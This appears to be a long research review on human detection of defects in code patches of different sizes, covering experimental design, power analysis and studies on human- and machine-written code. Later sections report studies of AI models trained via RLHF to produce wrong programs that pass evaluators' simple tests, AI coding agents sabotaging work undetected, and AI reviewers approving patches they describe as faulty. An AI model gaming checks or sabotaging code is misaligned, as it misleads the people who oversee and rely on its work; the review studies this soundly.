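| reviewer | How much better or worse this person is than the average reviewer |
| patch | How much easier or harder this patch is than others of the same size and type |

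The model is "mixed" because it treats reviewers and patches as samples from larger groups. The experimenters want conclusions that apply beyond these 90 reviewers and these particular patches. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that results can be generalised to new materials only if the model includes random variation between materials as well as between people. Some researchers instead run one analysis averaged over people and another averaged over materials. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this approach doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate.

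Suppose reviewers detect a local defect in 70% of 50-line patches, and each doubling in length multiplies the odds by 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they show how to turn an odds ratio into a detection curve:

| Changed lines | Odds of detection | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.33 | 70% |
| 100 | 1.40 | 58% |
| 200 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 400 | 0.50 | 34% |
| 800 | 0.30 | 23% |

As in Braz and colleagues' experiment, the odds of detection change more than the detection rate. The first doubling lowers the odds by about 40%, but it lowers the rate from 70% to 58%, a relative fall of about 17%.

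The β₃ term tests the claim that reviewers of large patches can still check single lines but lose track of how they fit together. Suppose detection starts at 70% for both kinds of defect, and each doubling of patch size multiplies the odds of detection by 0.9 for local defects and 0.6 for delocalised ones. At 800 lines, reviewers would catch about 60% of the local defects and 23% of the delocalised ones.

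These rates are for an average reviewer and an average patch. The overall rate across a mixed group of reviewers would fall somewhat less steeply. The equation also assumes that every doubling of patch size has the same effect on the odds of detection. It would fit poorly if detection held steady up to 200 lines and then dropped sharply, for example with rates of 70% at 50 lines, 70% at 200 and 23% at 800. The experimenters can check this assumption by estimating a separate rate for each of the three sizes.

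### How many reviews are enough

The power of an experiment is its chance of finding an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, describe as a compromise between certainty and cost. For two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the approximate number of independent reviews needed at each size:

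n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to 80% power. To tell a 60% detection rate from a 40% one, the experimenters need 7.85 × 0.48/0.04, or about 95 reviews of defective patches at each size. Smaller effects require many more reviews, with about 385 at each size needed to tell 60% from 50%.

"Independent" means that each review comes from a different person. If the same person does several, a careful reviewer will do well on most of them and a careless one badly, so each extra review adds less information. The intraclass correlation measures how strong this resemblance is, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of a person's reviews turn out alike). If each person does m reviews, all at the same patch size, the required number grows by this factor:

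1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each person does six reviews and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so the number of reviews needed at each size rises from 95 to about 142. That takes 24 people per size, far fewer than the 95 needed if each person did one review. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and a small pilot study would help to estimate it.

Rotating patches in the nine-group plan avoids this penalty in the comparison of sizes, because each reviewer sees every size and a careful reviewer raises detection at all of them. But ten reviewers per group is still too few, since they produce only 60 reviews of defective patches at each size. If detection fell from 60% to 40%, the experiment would have only about a 61% chance of finding the fall. Sixteen reviewers per group would produce 96 such reviews at each size and raise that chance to about 80%. At two and a half hours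 each, these 144 people would spend about 360 hours reviewing.

Testing whether size affects delocalised defects more than local ones would take even more reviews, because the comparison uses four detection rates instead of two, and each adds uncertainty. If detection falls by 20 percentage points more for delocalised defects, the experimenters need about 190 reviews of each kind of defect at each of the two sizes, or 760 in all.

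### Why a few defects can't settle the question

None of these calculations account for reviewers seeing the same few defects. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to playing recorded calls to primates, gives a simple example of the problem. If 40 animals each hear two recordings that stand for two types of call, the results apply only to those two recordings, because the animals may have reacted to an odd noise on one of them. In the same way, a thousand reviews of the refund patch can establish only how patch size affects detection of the `<= 30` error, not detection of defects in general.

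Detection may vary more across defects and patches than across reviewing conditions. In an exploratory comparison of Haiku at high effort with Opus at medium effort, Shen and colleagues found that the choice of patch explained 56% of the variation in catches, while the model and effort setting explained 5%.

The nine-group plan puts each defect into patches of all three sizes, so a defect that is hard everywhere doesn't distort the comparison. But size may still matter more for some defects than for others. Suppose the average fall from 50 to 800 lines is 20 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between defects. Suppose also that so many people take part that the experimenters know the fall for every tested defect exactly. They would still be unsure about the average for all defects of this kind:

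| Defects tested | 95% confidence interval for the average fall |
|---|---|
| 3 | −17 to 57 points |
| 12 | 10 to 30 points |
| 30 | 14 to 26 points |

With three defects, as in the nine-group plan, the interval runs from a sizeable improvement in detection to a collapse, and adding reviewers cannot narrow it. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when many people respond to the same materials, adding participants raises power only up to a maximum, which depends on the materials and can be low. In an example from word-production research in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024), power for one effect stayed below 60% with 20 items, even with 96 participants, but with 90 items, 45 participants were enough to pass 80%.

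Psychologists can avoid this problem more easily than software researchers. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens suggest about 40 participants and 40 stimuli, but a stimulus there may be a single word, whereas no one can review 40 patches of 800 lines in an afternoon.

No reviewer has to see every defect, so the same 90 reviewers could cover 30 features instead of three. The experimenters would make ten copies of the nine-group plan, each with its own three features and one reviewer per group. The total would still be 270 reviews, with 30 of each combination of size and defect type. This would take more preparation, because the experimenters would need 270 patches instead of 27, each with its own checks. They also couldn't tell whether an unusual result came from the patch or the reviewer, since only one person would review each patch. Fifteen features with two reviewers per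 patch would be a reasonable compromise.

With that many features, the regression should include a term for each feature and let the effect of size vary between features. Brysbaert and Stevens recommend the equivalent for experiments on words, where some words are easier than others and some are more affected by the experimental condition. Three features are too few to estimate this variation with any confidence.

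### When detection seems not to fall

Suppose reviewers explain the defect in 36 of 60 small patches (60%) and 33 of 60 large ones (55%). The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.58), but this doesn't show that size has no effect. Ignoring differences between defects, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 13. With ten times as many reviews and the same rates, it would run from a fall of 11 points to a rise of about 1, which would be much better evidence that any fall is modest.

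To claim that size makes no important difference, experimenters have to say in advance how large a fall in detection they would consider unimportant. Shen and colleagues did this with a margin of 15 percentage points when they tested whether medium effort was as good as high effort. Opus accepted 1.8 points more of the wrong patches at medium effort, with an interval from −6.5 to 10.8, so even the upper limit was within the margin. For Sonnet, the difference was 10.9 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 23.4. That interval includes zero, so Sonnet may have been equally good at both settings, but it also includes differences well beyond 15 points, so the researchers were right not to call the settings equivalent.

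The result for Opus also depended on which patches were counted. Without the 32 wrong patches whose stricter tests may have required too much, only 23 remained, and the upper limit rose to 23.6 points.

For the insurer's patches, a fall of ten percentage points might be a sensible margin. If reviewers really detect 60% of the defects at both sizes, the experimenters would need about 377 independent reviews per size for an 80% chance of ruling out a fall that large. That is about four times as many as they would need to detect a fall from 60% to 40%.

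## Results from human-written changes of different sizes

The closest real counterpart to the insurer experiment used code written by people. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, most of them professional developers, review one small and two large patches with known defects. They caught 59% of the defects in the small patch and 35% of those in the large ones. With only three patches, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from size.

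### One small patch and two large ones

All three patches came from the history of jEdit, a text editor for programmers that none of the participants had worked on. The small patch lets users rearrange columns in a file browser. Of the two large patches, Patch A moves file operations to a newer way of running background tasks, so much of it is relocated code. Patch B is shorter but more intricate, and lets users combine two kinds of text search. The large patches contained three natural defects between them, and the researchers seeded the others.

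Participants worked in a web browser that showed the old and new code side by side. They could not open the rest of the program, but they didn't need it to notice the defects. They were told to look only for incorrect behaviour and to report anything they suspected. They had no time limit.

| | Small patch | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
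| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Detection rate, all defects | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Detection rate, local defects | 50% | 35% | 41% |
| Detection rate, delocalised defects | 76% | 35% | 21% |

The overall rates depend on which defects were in each patch, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single type of defect. In the small patch, a function for moving a column takes the old position followed by the new one, but the calling code passes them in reverse. A reviewer has to compare the call with the function's definition to see the error. Of the 50 participants, 38 (76%) found it. Patch A had two swaps of the same type. 19 participants (38%) found one, and 16 (32%) found the other.

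Every participant reviewed both patches, so the difference can't come from having better reviewers on the small one. Of the 50 participants, 20 caught the swap in the small patch but missed the more easily found of the two swaps in patch A, and one did the reverse. The detection rate for that swap in patch A was therefore 38 percentage points lower than for the swap in the small patch (95% confidence interval about 23 to 53). The interval accounts for the limited number of participants, but not for the use of only one small patch, which may have been unusually easy.

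The odds of finding a swap fell from about 3.2 at 31 lines to 0.54 at 490. That is about four doublings in size, so each doubling multiplied the odds by roughly 0.64 on average. Two sizes can't show the shape of the detection curve, and the overall detection rates suggest that it may not be smooth, since detection was 35% in both large patches although one was twice as long as the other.

Patch B was shorter than patch A but had more branching, scoring 83 on a standard measure compared with 57. The extra complexity may have cancelled out the benefit of the shorter length. Alternatively, detection may fall quickly at first as changes get larger and then level off. Baum and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their data can't distinguish between them.

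### What else differed between the patches

The small and large patches contained different swaps, whereas a nested design would have put the same defect in both. In the small patch, the faulty call came directly after the function's definition, and both fitted on one screen. The researchers classed defects only as local or delocalised and did not account for how far apart the pieces were, so distance may explain some of the fall.

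The small patch also always came first, so participants may have been more tired when they reached the large ones. This doesn't seem to have made much difference to how often they found the swaps. They found patch A's two swaps 36% and 32% of the time when it was the second review, and 40% and 32% of the time when it was the third. Having already encountered a swap in the small patch should, if anything, have helped. Participants did find fewer defects overall in the second large review, an average of 3.0 compared with 3.7 in the first, but they also spent less time on it, 21 minutes compared with 30.

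Reading speed is a more serious rival explanation. Based on average times, participants reviewed about 220 lines an hour for the small patch, 520 for patch B and 1,230 for patch A. *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) summarises older guidance on code inspection, which recommends limits of between 90 and 200 lines an hour. Participants were close to that range only for the small patch.

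The prize may have encouraged participants to hurry, because only those who found more defects per hour than the median could enter the draw, in which three people won €200 each. Participants may also have read longer code differently. Eye-tracking studies summarised by di Biase and colleagues found that reviewers who spent longer reading all the code before examining the details found defects sooner. Reviewers can do that first reading quickly for 31 lines, but may well skip it for 490.

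The large patches also had far fewer defects per thousand lines, with 43 in patch B and 18 in patch A, compared with about 97 in the small patch. All three rates are far higher than reviewers normally see, and one participant remarked on how bad the code was. Since every patch contained defects, the experiment can't show whether reviewers became more or less willing to object as patches grew.

The fall was probably smaller in this experiment than it would be for typical developers, because many participants dropped out. Of the 92 people who submitted a review of the small patch, only 50 finished all three reviews. Those who dropped out had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small patch, so those who stayed were probably better at the task and more motivated.

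### Overload or less effort

Reviewers might miss more in a large patch because it exceeds what they can keep in mind, or because they choose to put less effort into each line. To investigate, Baum and colleagues gave 45 of the participants a test of working memory, the short-term store that people use while thinking. Participants had to remember a series of letters and solve an arithmetic problem after each one.

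People with higher memory scores found more delocalised defects. The correlation was 0.24 (p = 0.019), on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. When two participants differed in both memory score and number of delocalised defects found, the one with the better memory had found more in about 62% of cases. For local defects, the correlation was very close to zero. We would expect this pattern if delocalised defects are hard to find because reviewers have to remember one piece of code while reading another.

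Time spent on the reviews correlated more strongly than memory did with finding delocalised defects (0.44), and it also correlated with finding local defects (0.28). Some people with excellent memory scores found few delocalised defects. The study can't prove that better memory caused people to find more of them, because researchers can't randomly assign people a better memory.

If overload explained the drop in large patches, the drop should have been steeper for people with weaker memories. The researchers tested for this with the swaps, and the result was not close to statistically significant. Half the memory scores were 45 or more out of 50, so there may have been too few people with weak memories to detect such a pattern. The researchers conclude that they can't tell whether overload or reduced effort caused the drop.

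Another part of the experiment changed the mental load without changing the code. Each participant saw the two large patches, one of them in an order that should in theory have been easier to follow. For 36 of the 50 participants, the easier order put related pieces close together and the harder one scattered them. The other 14 got two poor orders, the easier of which only kept the pieces of each file together. The researchers balanced which patch got which order. Participants found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the easier order and 7.0 with the harder one, but the results varied so much that this difference could be chance (p = 0.26). The researchers had wanted at least 60 participants for this comparison. More people rated the harder order as the more complicated (26, against 13 who said the opposite), so the order did have some effect on how the patches felt.

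If cognitive load is the problem, tools that reduce it should help. A University of Zurich study described in the magazine Horizons found that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. But in Braz and colleagues' security experiment, checklists added little to a simple instruction to look for security problems, perhaps because those reviewers were limited by their knowledge rather than their memory.

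### Defects that need code from elsewhere

Dunsmore's first experiment provides evidence about difficulty with length held constant. Students in a university course spent six weeks programming a library system in Java, then had up to two hours to review about 200 lines that extended it to let people borrow and reserve videos. One group of 18 students received a version with ten defects, and another group of 23 received the same code with a mostly different set of ten. Some of the defects were natural and others were seeded. The groups found 6.3 and 6.7 defects on average, in a little under 80 minutes.

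Fully understanding nine of the 20 defects required information from outside the 200 lines, such as how another part of the library system worked. The detection rates for these nine defects averaged 51%, compared with 76% for the other eleven. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood describe many of the hard-to-find defects as "delocalised".

This gap depends heavily on a few defects. Both groups had the same faulty loop, which deleted items from a list while stepping through it, and none of the 41 students noticed it. The loop accounts for two of the nine defects. Without those two, the detection rate rises to 65% and the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 11.

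But the gap is over 30 points if one of the eleven defects classed as local is counted as delocalised instead. That defect was a misplaced function call. To see the problem, students had to understand the function, which appeared later in the same 200 lines, and relate it to the call. Only a third of the group found the defect.

Detection also depends on whether a defect leaves any other clue. Two of the nine defects were easy to find, with detection rates of 100% and 91%, because they contradicted a diagram the students had been given and what they knew about libraries from everyday life. Students had trouble with defects that involved Java's built-in libraries, but they may not have known how those libraries behaved. The effects of distance and missing knowledge are therefore hard to separate in these results.

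Dunsmore designed this experiment to explore what makes defects hard to find, and looked for common features after seeing which defects the students had missed. The experiment is therefore a good source of a hypothesis but a weak test of one. In a follow-up survey, 12 of 13 professionals said that problematic defects were those where the necessary information was spread over several classes (the units into which Java and similar languages divide a program). Their answers fit the pattern, but so few opinions add little evidence.

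Later work by the same team suggests that the disadvantage can vary. In its third experiment, 69 students looked for 14 defects, eight of them delocalised, using one of three reading methods. On average, students who used a checklist found 7.3 defects, those who wrote a summary of each function found 6.2, and those who traced typical uses of the program found 5.7. The delocalised defects were no longer concentrated among the hardest to find, but the program and the defects had also changed, so the reading methods may not explain the difference.

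### Why everyday records can't isolate size

Observational studies cover far more patches than any experiment. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, examined 28,127 reviews at Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, and found that 54% of the reviewed patches introduced bugs. They identified these patches by working backwards from later repairs:

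1. Find a patch whose description refers to a bug report, and treat it as a fix.
2. List the lines that the fix removed or replaced.
3. Look up which earlier patch last changed each of those lines.
4. Discard any patch that joined the program after somebody had reported the bug.

If someone later corrected the insurer's `<= 30` to `< 30`, this method would trace the error to the patch that introduced `<= 30`. In a manual check of 429 suspected links, 39 (9%) were wrong because they concerned only formatting, comments or blank lines. The method also ignores lines that a fix adds, so it can't trace a forgotten check to an earlier patch when the fix only inserts the check.

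The 54% is a share of patches, not the share of defects that reviewers missed, so a higher figure for large patches could not show that reviewers did worse on them. Suppose that reviewers were equally good at every patch size, and that each line had a 1% chance of containing a defect they missed. A patch of 34 lines, the median at Mozilla, would then have a 29% chance of containing at least one such defect, and a patch of 340 lines would have a 97% chance.

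Counting the defects that reviewers report has the opposite problem, because the count can easily rise with patch size while the detection rate falls. Baum and colleagues cite research on open-source projects in which reviewers found more defects in larger patches. For example, if reviewers have a 60% chance of catching the only defect in a 50-line patch and catch 30% of the 16 defects in an 800-line patch, they will report an average of 0.6 defects in the small patch and 4.8 in the large one.

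Researchers can adjust for length, but large patches also differ in other ways. Some consist mostly of moved or imported code and carry little risk per line, while others redesign a central part of the program. The largest patch in the Mozilla data, at about 1.1 million lines, imported an outside library. Because of patches like this, Kononenko and colleagues removed the largest 5%, which left nothing above 650 lines. Their results therefore don't cover a patch as large as the insurer's 800-line version.

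Large and small patches may also come from different developers. Mozilla accepts patches from its core developers and from casual contributors, and if the core developers write most of the large ones, those patches may have fewer defects per line than a beginner's small fix. Mozilla also requires an additional "super review" for patches that alter its core infrastructure, and reviewers can pass a patch to someone better qualified. This extra care could hide a harmful effect of size. If overworked reviewers rush through large patches, that could exaggerate the effect, and the study did find links between missed bugs and reviewers' workload and experience.

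The common advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time also rests on observational data, from a 2006 study of code reviews at Cisco published by SmartBear, which sells review software. The study measured reviews by defects reported per thousand lines, which can fall even if the detection rate doesn't. If a 200-line patch and a 1,000-line patch each have two defects and a reviewer finds one in each, the detection rate is 50% both times, but reported defects drop from five per thousand lines to one.

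In the jEdit experiment, detection had already fallen to 35% in the 233-line patch and was no lower in the 490-line patch. This doesn't suggest that detection starts to fall at 400 lines. The advice could still be sensible, since shorter reviews may well be better.

### How strongly this supports the three claims

There is fairly good evidence that people catch a smaller share of defects in large patches of human-written code than in small ones. The drop in the jEdit experiment was too big to be explained by chance differences between reviewers, and a 1997 study of design inspections in industry, cited by Baum and colleagues, also found better detection with smaller workloads. But large patches usually differ from small ones in more than length, and the evidence that length alone causes the drop is much weaker. When di Biase and colleagues split the same code into two pull requests, they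 found no clear benefit, although their patch was short and their groups were small.

Several results suggest that difficulty lowers detection. Delocalised defects were harder to find than local ones within the same 200 lines, and a good working memory seemed to help only with the delocalised ones. In the jEdit patches, detection of delocalised defects fell from 76% in the small patch to an average of 27% in the large ones, while detection of local defects fell only from 50% to 38%. The local and delocalised forms of the insurer's defect are meant to reveal this kind of difference. However, the 76% comes from a single defect whose two halves were on the same screen, so the contrast deserves little weight.

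None of these studies can test whether more capable author models make defects harder to catch, because people wrote all the code.

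## Results from machine-written code

As of December 2026, no known experiment had put defects into AI-written patches of different sizes and measured how many of the defects people caught. The closest one compares simple and complex code, but it tests the effect of AI authorship only through a label on the code. Other researchers have shown people real machine-written code, including programs from a model trained with a reward that approximated human approval, but did not control the code's length or difficulty.

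### Simple code, complex code and an AI label

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, had 385 participants review a set of changes that included a proposed revision. A revision is a modification to one snippet of code that responds to a reviewer's comment and that the reader can accept or reject with a single click. Participants saw either simple or complex code, with the revision labeled as written by a person or by an AI. Only some of the revisions were correct.

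People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex (p < 0.05). This supports the claim that difficulty lowers detection, and the sample was much larger than the 50 people in Baum and colleagues' jEdit experiment. But this study tested only two levels of complexity, so it can't show the shape of a detection curve. Judging one revision is also a much smaller job than judging an 800-line patch.

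People may accept more bad code because their judgement has got worse or because they have become more willing to accept any code. Suppose people reading simple code accept 40% of the incorrect revisions and 80% of the correct ones. If complex code raises these figures to 55% and 90%, people can still tell good revisions from bad about as well as before (d′ is about 1.1 in both cases), but they have become more willing to accept both. If complexity raises only the first figure, to 55%, d′ falls to about 0.7, which means their judgement has got worse. Singh and colleagues expected some increase in willingness to accept, since they predicted that people under strain would rely on whatever suggestion was available.

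The AI label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, and there was no clear sign that it changed the effect of complexity. This is a little surprising given the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Of the 239 practitioners surveyed in 31 countries, 65% said they start with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in a human-written one. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one. The respondents may be stricter at work, where they know more about the author and have to keep working with the code, or they may be less strict than they think.

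Experiments that only label code as AI-generated can't show how people review code that a model actually wrote, because the label changes only what reviewers believe. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) deliberately took this approach. It used human-written code from before October 2021, injected faults into it, and added comments to some parts saying that a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI had generated them. It then tracked reviewers' eye movements, and its title states the result. In Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft, one of the four snippets was AI-written, but it was the only one without a seeded bug.

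### Patches from automatic repair tools

Programs that repair bugs automatically are older than today's coding agents, and many try changes until the tests pass. Their patches are a good source of natural defects because patches that pass the tests are often still wrong. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, cite a comparison in which the best tool correctly fixed only 54 of 395 bugs, even though it was given each bug's exact location.

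Papotti and colleagues gave master's students in Amsterdam 34 patches for seven real security flaws in Java programs. The patches came from seven tools and had all passed the tests. Three experts had already classified each patch as correct, wrong, or partly correct, meaning that it closed the security hole but might break something else. The students saw the old and new code side by side and sorted the patches into the same three groups. The researchers kept 72 valid submissions.

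The paper reports that students identified wrong patches more easily than correct ones. Its chart puts the rates at 43% of wrong patches judged wrong and 24% of correct patches judged correct. The counts it lists for each patch give a different figure for the wrong patches:

| Experts' verdict | Students said wrong | Students said partly correct | Students said correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
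| Partly correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

By either set of figures, the students judged wrong patches more accurately than correct ones. Going by the counts, the main reason was probably that they called most patches wrong, including more than half of the correct ones. If a verdict of "wrong" counts as an objection, their hit rate was 67% and their false-alarm rate 56%, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. Pooling the students probably understates d′ somewhat, but they clearly found it hard to tell correct patches from wrong ones.

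Papotti and colleagues find the result encouraging for code review because it suggests that reviewers can quickly discard bad patches. The high rate of false alarms makes that conclusion doubtful. For one flaw, three of the five patches were correct, but more than half of the students judged each of these three wrong. Some objected that the patches only deleted code, while others saw that the deleted code had served no purpose.

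The students also had to choose one patch to adopt for each flaw, which may be why they judged so many of the others to be wrong. For the four flaws that had at least one correct patch, 51% of the students' choices were correct, compared with the 36% expected from random picks. Nearly all of that advantage came from two of the four flaws, and on the other two the students did no better than chance.

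Most of the students had never looked for security flaws before, so experienced reviewers would probably do better. The patches also varied in ways nobody controlled, so the results can't show whether size or difficulty made them harder to judge.

The second half of the experiment tested the effect of a tool's reputation. The researchers told the students that one of the tools specialised in security, then let them change their choices. They truthfully named SeqTrans as the specialist to one group and falsely named a general-purpose tool to the other. In both groups, more students then adopted patches from the named tool.

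The change did not depend on whether those patches were right. In the group that heard the truth, 36 switches went from one wrong patch to another, and 17 went from a correct patch to a wrong one. SeqTrans had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven flaws, so following its reputation was usually a mistake. No group took a second look without hearing about a specialist, and some students might have changed their minds anyway. But thinking again would not explain why they moved towards the named tool. That shift is one more reason to hide the names of author models from reviewers.

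### A model trained to pass inspection

The claim that people catch fewer defects as the models that write the code improve usually rests on an argument about training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, the training can't discourage it and may reward answers whose mistakes are hard to see.

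Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in programming and in answering questions about long stories. For programming, they compared programs written by a small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, before and after this kind of training. The problems came from a public collection and had an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

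The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this substitute because evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The reward matched the evaluators' later judgements almost as closely as one evaluator's judgements matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

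Ten students with experience in Python then judged the programs, without knowing which version of the model had written them. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on inputs of their own. The training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but it had a large effect on the evaluators:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
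| Judgements of all programs that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

To make the first comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that both versions of the model had got wrong. The evaluators' detection rate fell from about 70% before the model's training to 52% after it. This measure is generous, because evaluators didn't have to say what was wrong, and an answer of "50% sure" counted as a rejection. Laziness is an unlikely explanation for the fall, given the time evaluators spent. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training, but with so few people the evidence for a general effect is only just significant (p = 0.049).

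Wen and colleagues found that before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. These programs also had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make a program easier to follow, so evaluators relied more on running them. In one example, the evaluator was fooled by the trained model's program but not by the original model's, even though the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%.

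In the insurer's refund program, running the code reveals the defect only if the reviewer tries a policy with exactly 30 days left. Suppose the two simplest tests cover customers with 73 and 10 days left. A model can earn its reward by passing those two tests without getting the 30-day case right. A reviewer who tries similar numbers will see correct refunds and approve the program.

The experiment is useful but indirect evidence about the capability claim. The model became harder to check without becoming better at programming, so the experiment tested the effect of a particular reward rather than of greater ability. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, its programs became more accurate, and the incorrect ones misled people far less often. A more capable model could therefore be easier or harder to review, depending on what its training rewarded.

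Detection may also have fallen partly because the trained model wrote more complicated code, which is harder to check. To isolate this effect, Wen and colleagues would have needed to compare programs of equal length and complexity from before and after the training. They also based the reward on these evaluators' testing habits, so people who test differently might have been harder to fool.

### What the critics dispute

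In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the training software produced much of the effect. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the claim that Wen and colleagues used a normal training process.

Their main evidence concerns the questions about stories. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software cut them off after 482, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The model that assigned rewards was not given the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding convincing.

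Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original setup. Next, they kept their other changes but cut the stories short again and hid them from the model that gave the rewards. Accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The cut stories therefore can't fully explain the original result.

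The objection is weaker for programming. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the software's limit, so the model sometimes had to write a program from an incomplete description. Chandna and colleagues think this may have contributed to the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. They made only small checks of the programming setup and did not repeat the test with human evaluators.

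Wen and colleagues reply that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They also say they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to read long documents. That is reasonable to study, but the paper should have mentioned it.

The dispute is mostly about how often ordinary training would produce such a model. It doesn't undo the finding that ten people, given these particular programs, accepted many more of the wrong ones after the model's training than before. But the experiment is outdated as evidence about current author models, because its model was tiny by today's standards and wrote short answers to set problems, not changes to a large existing program.

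### Newer tests of human judgement

More recent studies have tested people on the output of newer models, but they don't isolate the effect of capability. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines stating what should be true at a given point in a program. For the insurer, one might be `assert refund <= premium`. The programmers identified 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

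This is the reverse of what Papotti and colleagues found, probably in large part because the two groups differed in how readily they objected. The students objected to 67% of wrong patches and 56% of correct ones, while the programmers objected to 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones. The students therefore had the higher detection rate, but the programmers were better at telling right from wrong (a d′ of about 0.6, against 0.3). The tasks were too different to conclude much about the people from this comparison.

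In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), over 100 developers each worked with an AI coding agent for about five hours, and 94% did not detect sabotage. They were collaborating on a long task rather than reviewing a finished patch.

The best recent data on natural defects in AI-written patches come from AI reviewers. In Shen and colleagues' study, Claude models accepted a wrong patch in 290 reviews. In 106 of these they raised no concern, but in 163 they approved the patch despite describing a specific problem with how the code worked. Human reviewers may do the same, but nobody has tested them on the same patches.

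### What nobody has tested

None of the three claims about code outgrowing its reviewers has had its main test on AI-written code. No partial test of the size claim has turned up either. Singh and colleagues' comparison of simple and complex code comes close to testing the difficulty claim, but it includes only two levels of complexity and doesn't separate local defects from delocalised ones. The nearest substitute for a test of the capability claim is Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison.

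Some of the materials already exist. Shen and colleagues' 90 patches could go to human reviewers without planting any defects, since 55 of them are already wrong. *Fixed or Deleted?* describes 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects, 25 with planted defects and five clean. For each defect, an automatic check confirms that it is present in the pull request and absent from the original program. Either set could provide a first detection rate for human reviewers with little preparation, but a detection curve requires the same defect in patches of several sizes, which neither set has.

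The table lists the main experiments on machine-written code and a few that are similar in some other way. The last row describes the combination still missing from the research.

| Study | Who wrote the code | Defects | Reviewers | Sizes or levels compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | People | Mostly seeded | 50 people, mostly professionals | 31, 233 and 490 lines | Detection rate of 59% in the small patch and 35% in the large ones |
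| Singh and colleagues | Labelled as a person or an AI | Incorrect revisions | 385 participants | Low and high complexity | More incorrect revisions accepted at high complexity |
| *Same Scrutiny, More Time* | People, with some parts labelled as AI | Seeded | People | None | Same scrutiny, more time |
| Butler and colleagues | One of four snippets by an AI | Seeded, but none in the AI's snippet | 447 engineers | None | No detectable effect of the AI label on ratings |
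| Papotti and colleagues | Repair tools | Natural | 72 students | None | 67% of wrong patches judged wrong, but also 56% of correct ones |
| Wen and colleagues | One small AI model | Natural | 10 students | Before and after training | Wrong programs accepted 30% of the time before and 48% after |
| Pădurean and colleagues | A small AI model | Seeded and natural | 917 students | None | Students already knew that the code was faulty |
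| *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* | AI | Incorrect assertions | 86 programmers | None | 49% of incorrect assertions judged correctly |
| *Coding With "Enemy"* | AI agents | Deliberate sabotage | Over 100 developers | None | 94% did not detect it |
| Shen and colleagues | AI agents | Natural | AI models | Three effort settings | Defect named in 52% of reviews |
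| *The Specification as Quality Gate* | Functions prepared for the test | Seeded | AI models | Obvious to obscure rules | Detection rate from 0% to 100% |
| None found | AI | The same seeded defect at every size | People | Several sizes, such as 50, 200 and 800 lines | Unknown |

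## Reviewers who have an AI assistant

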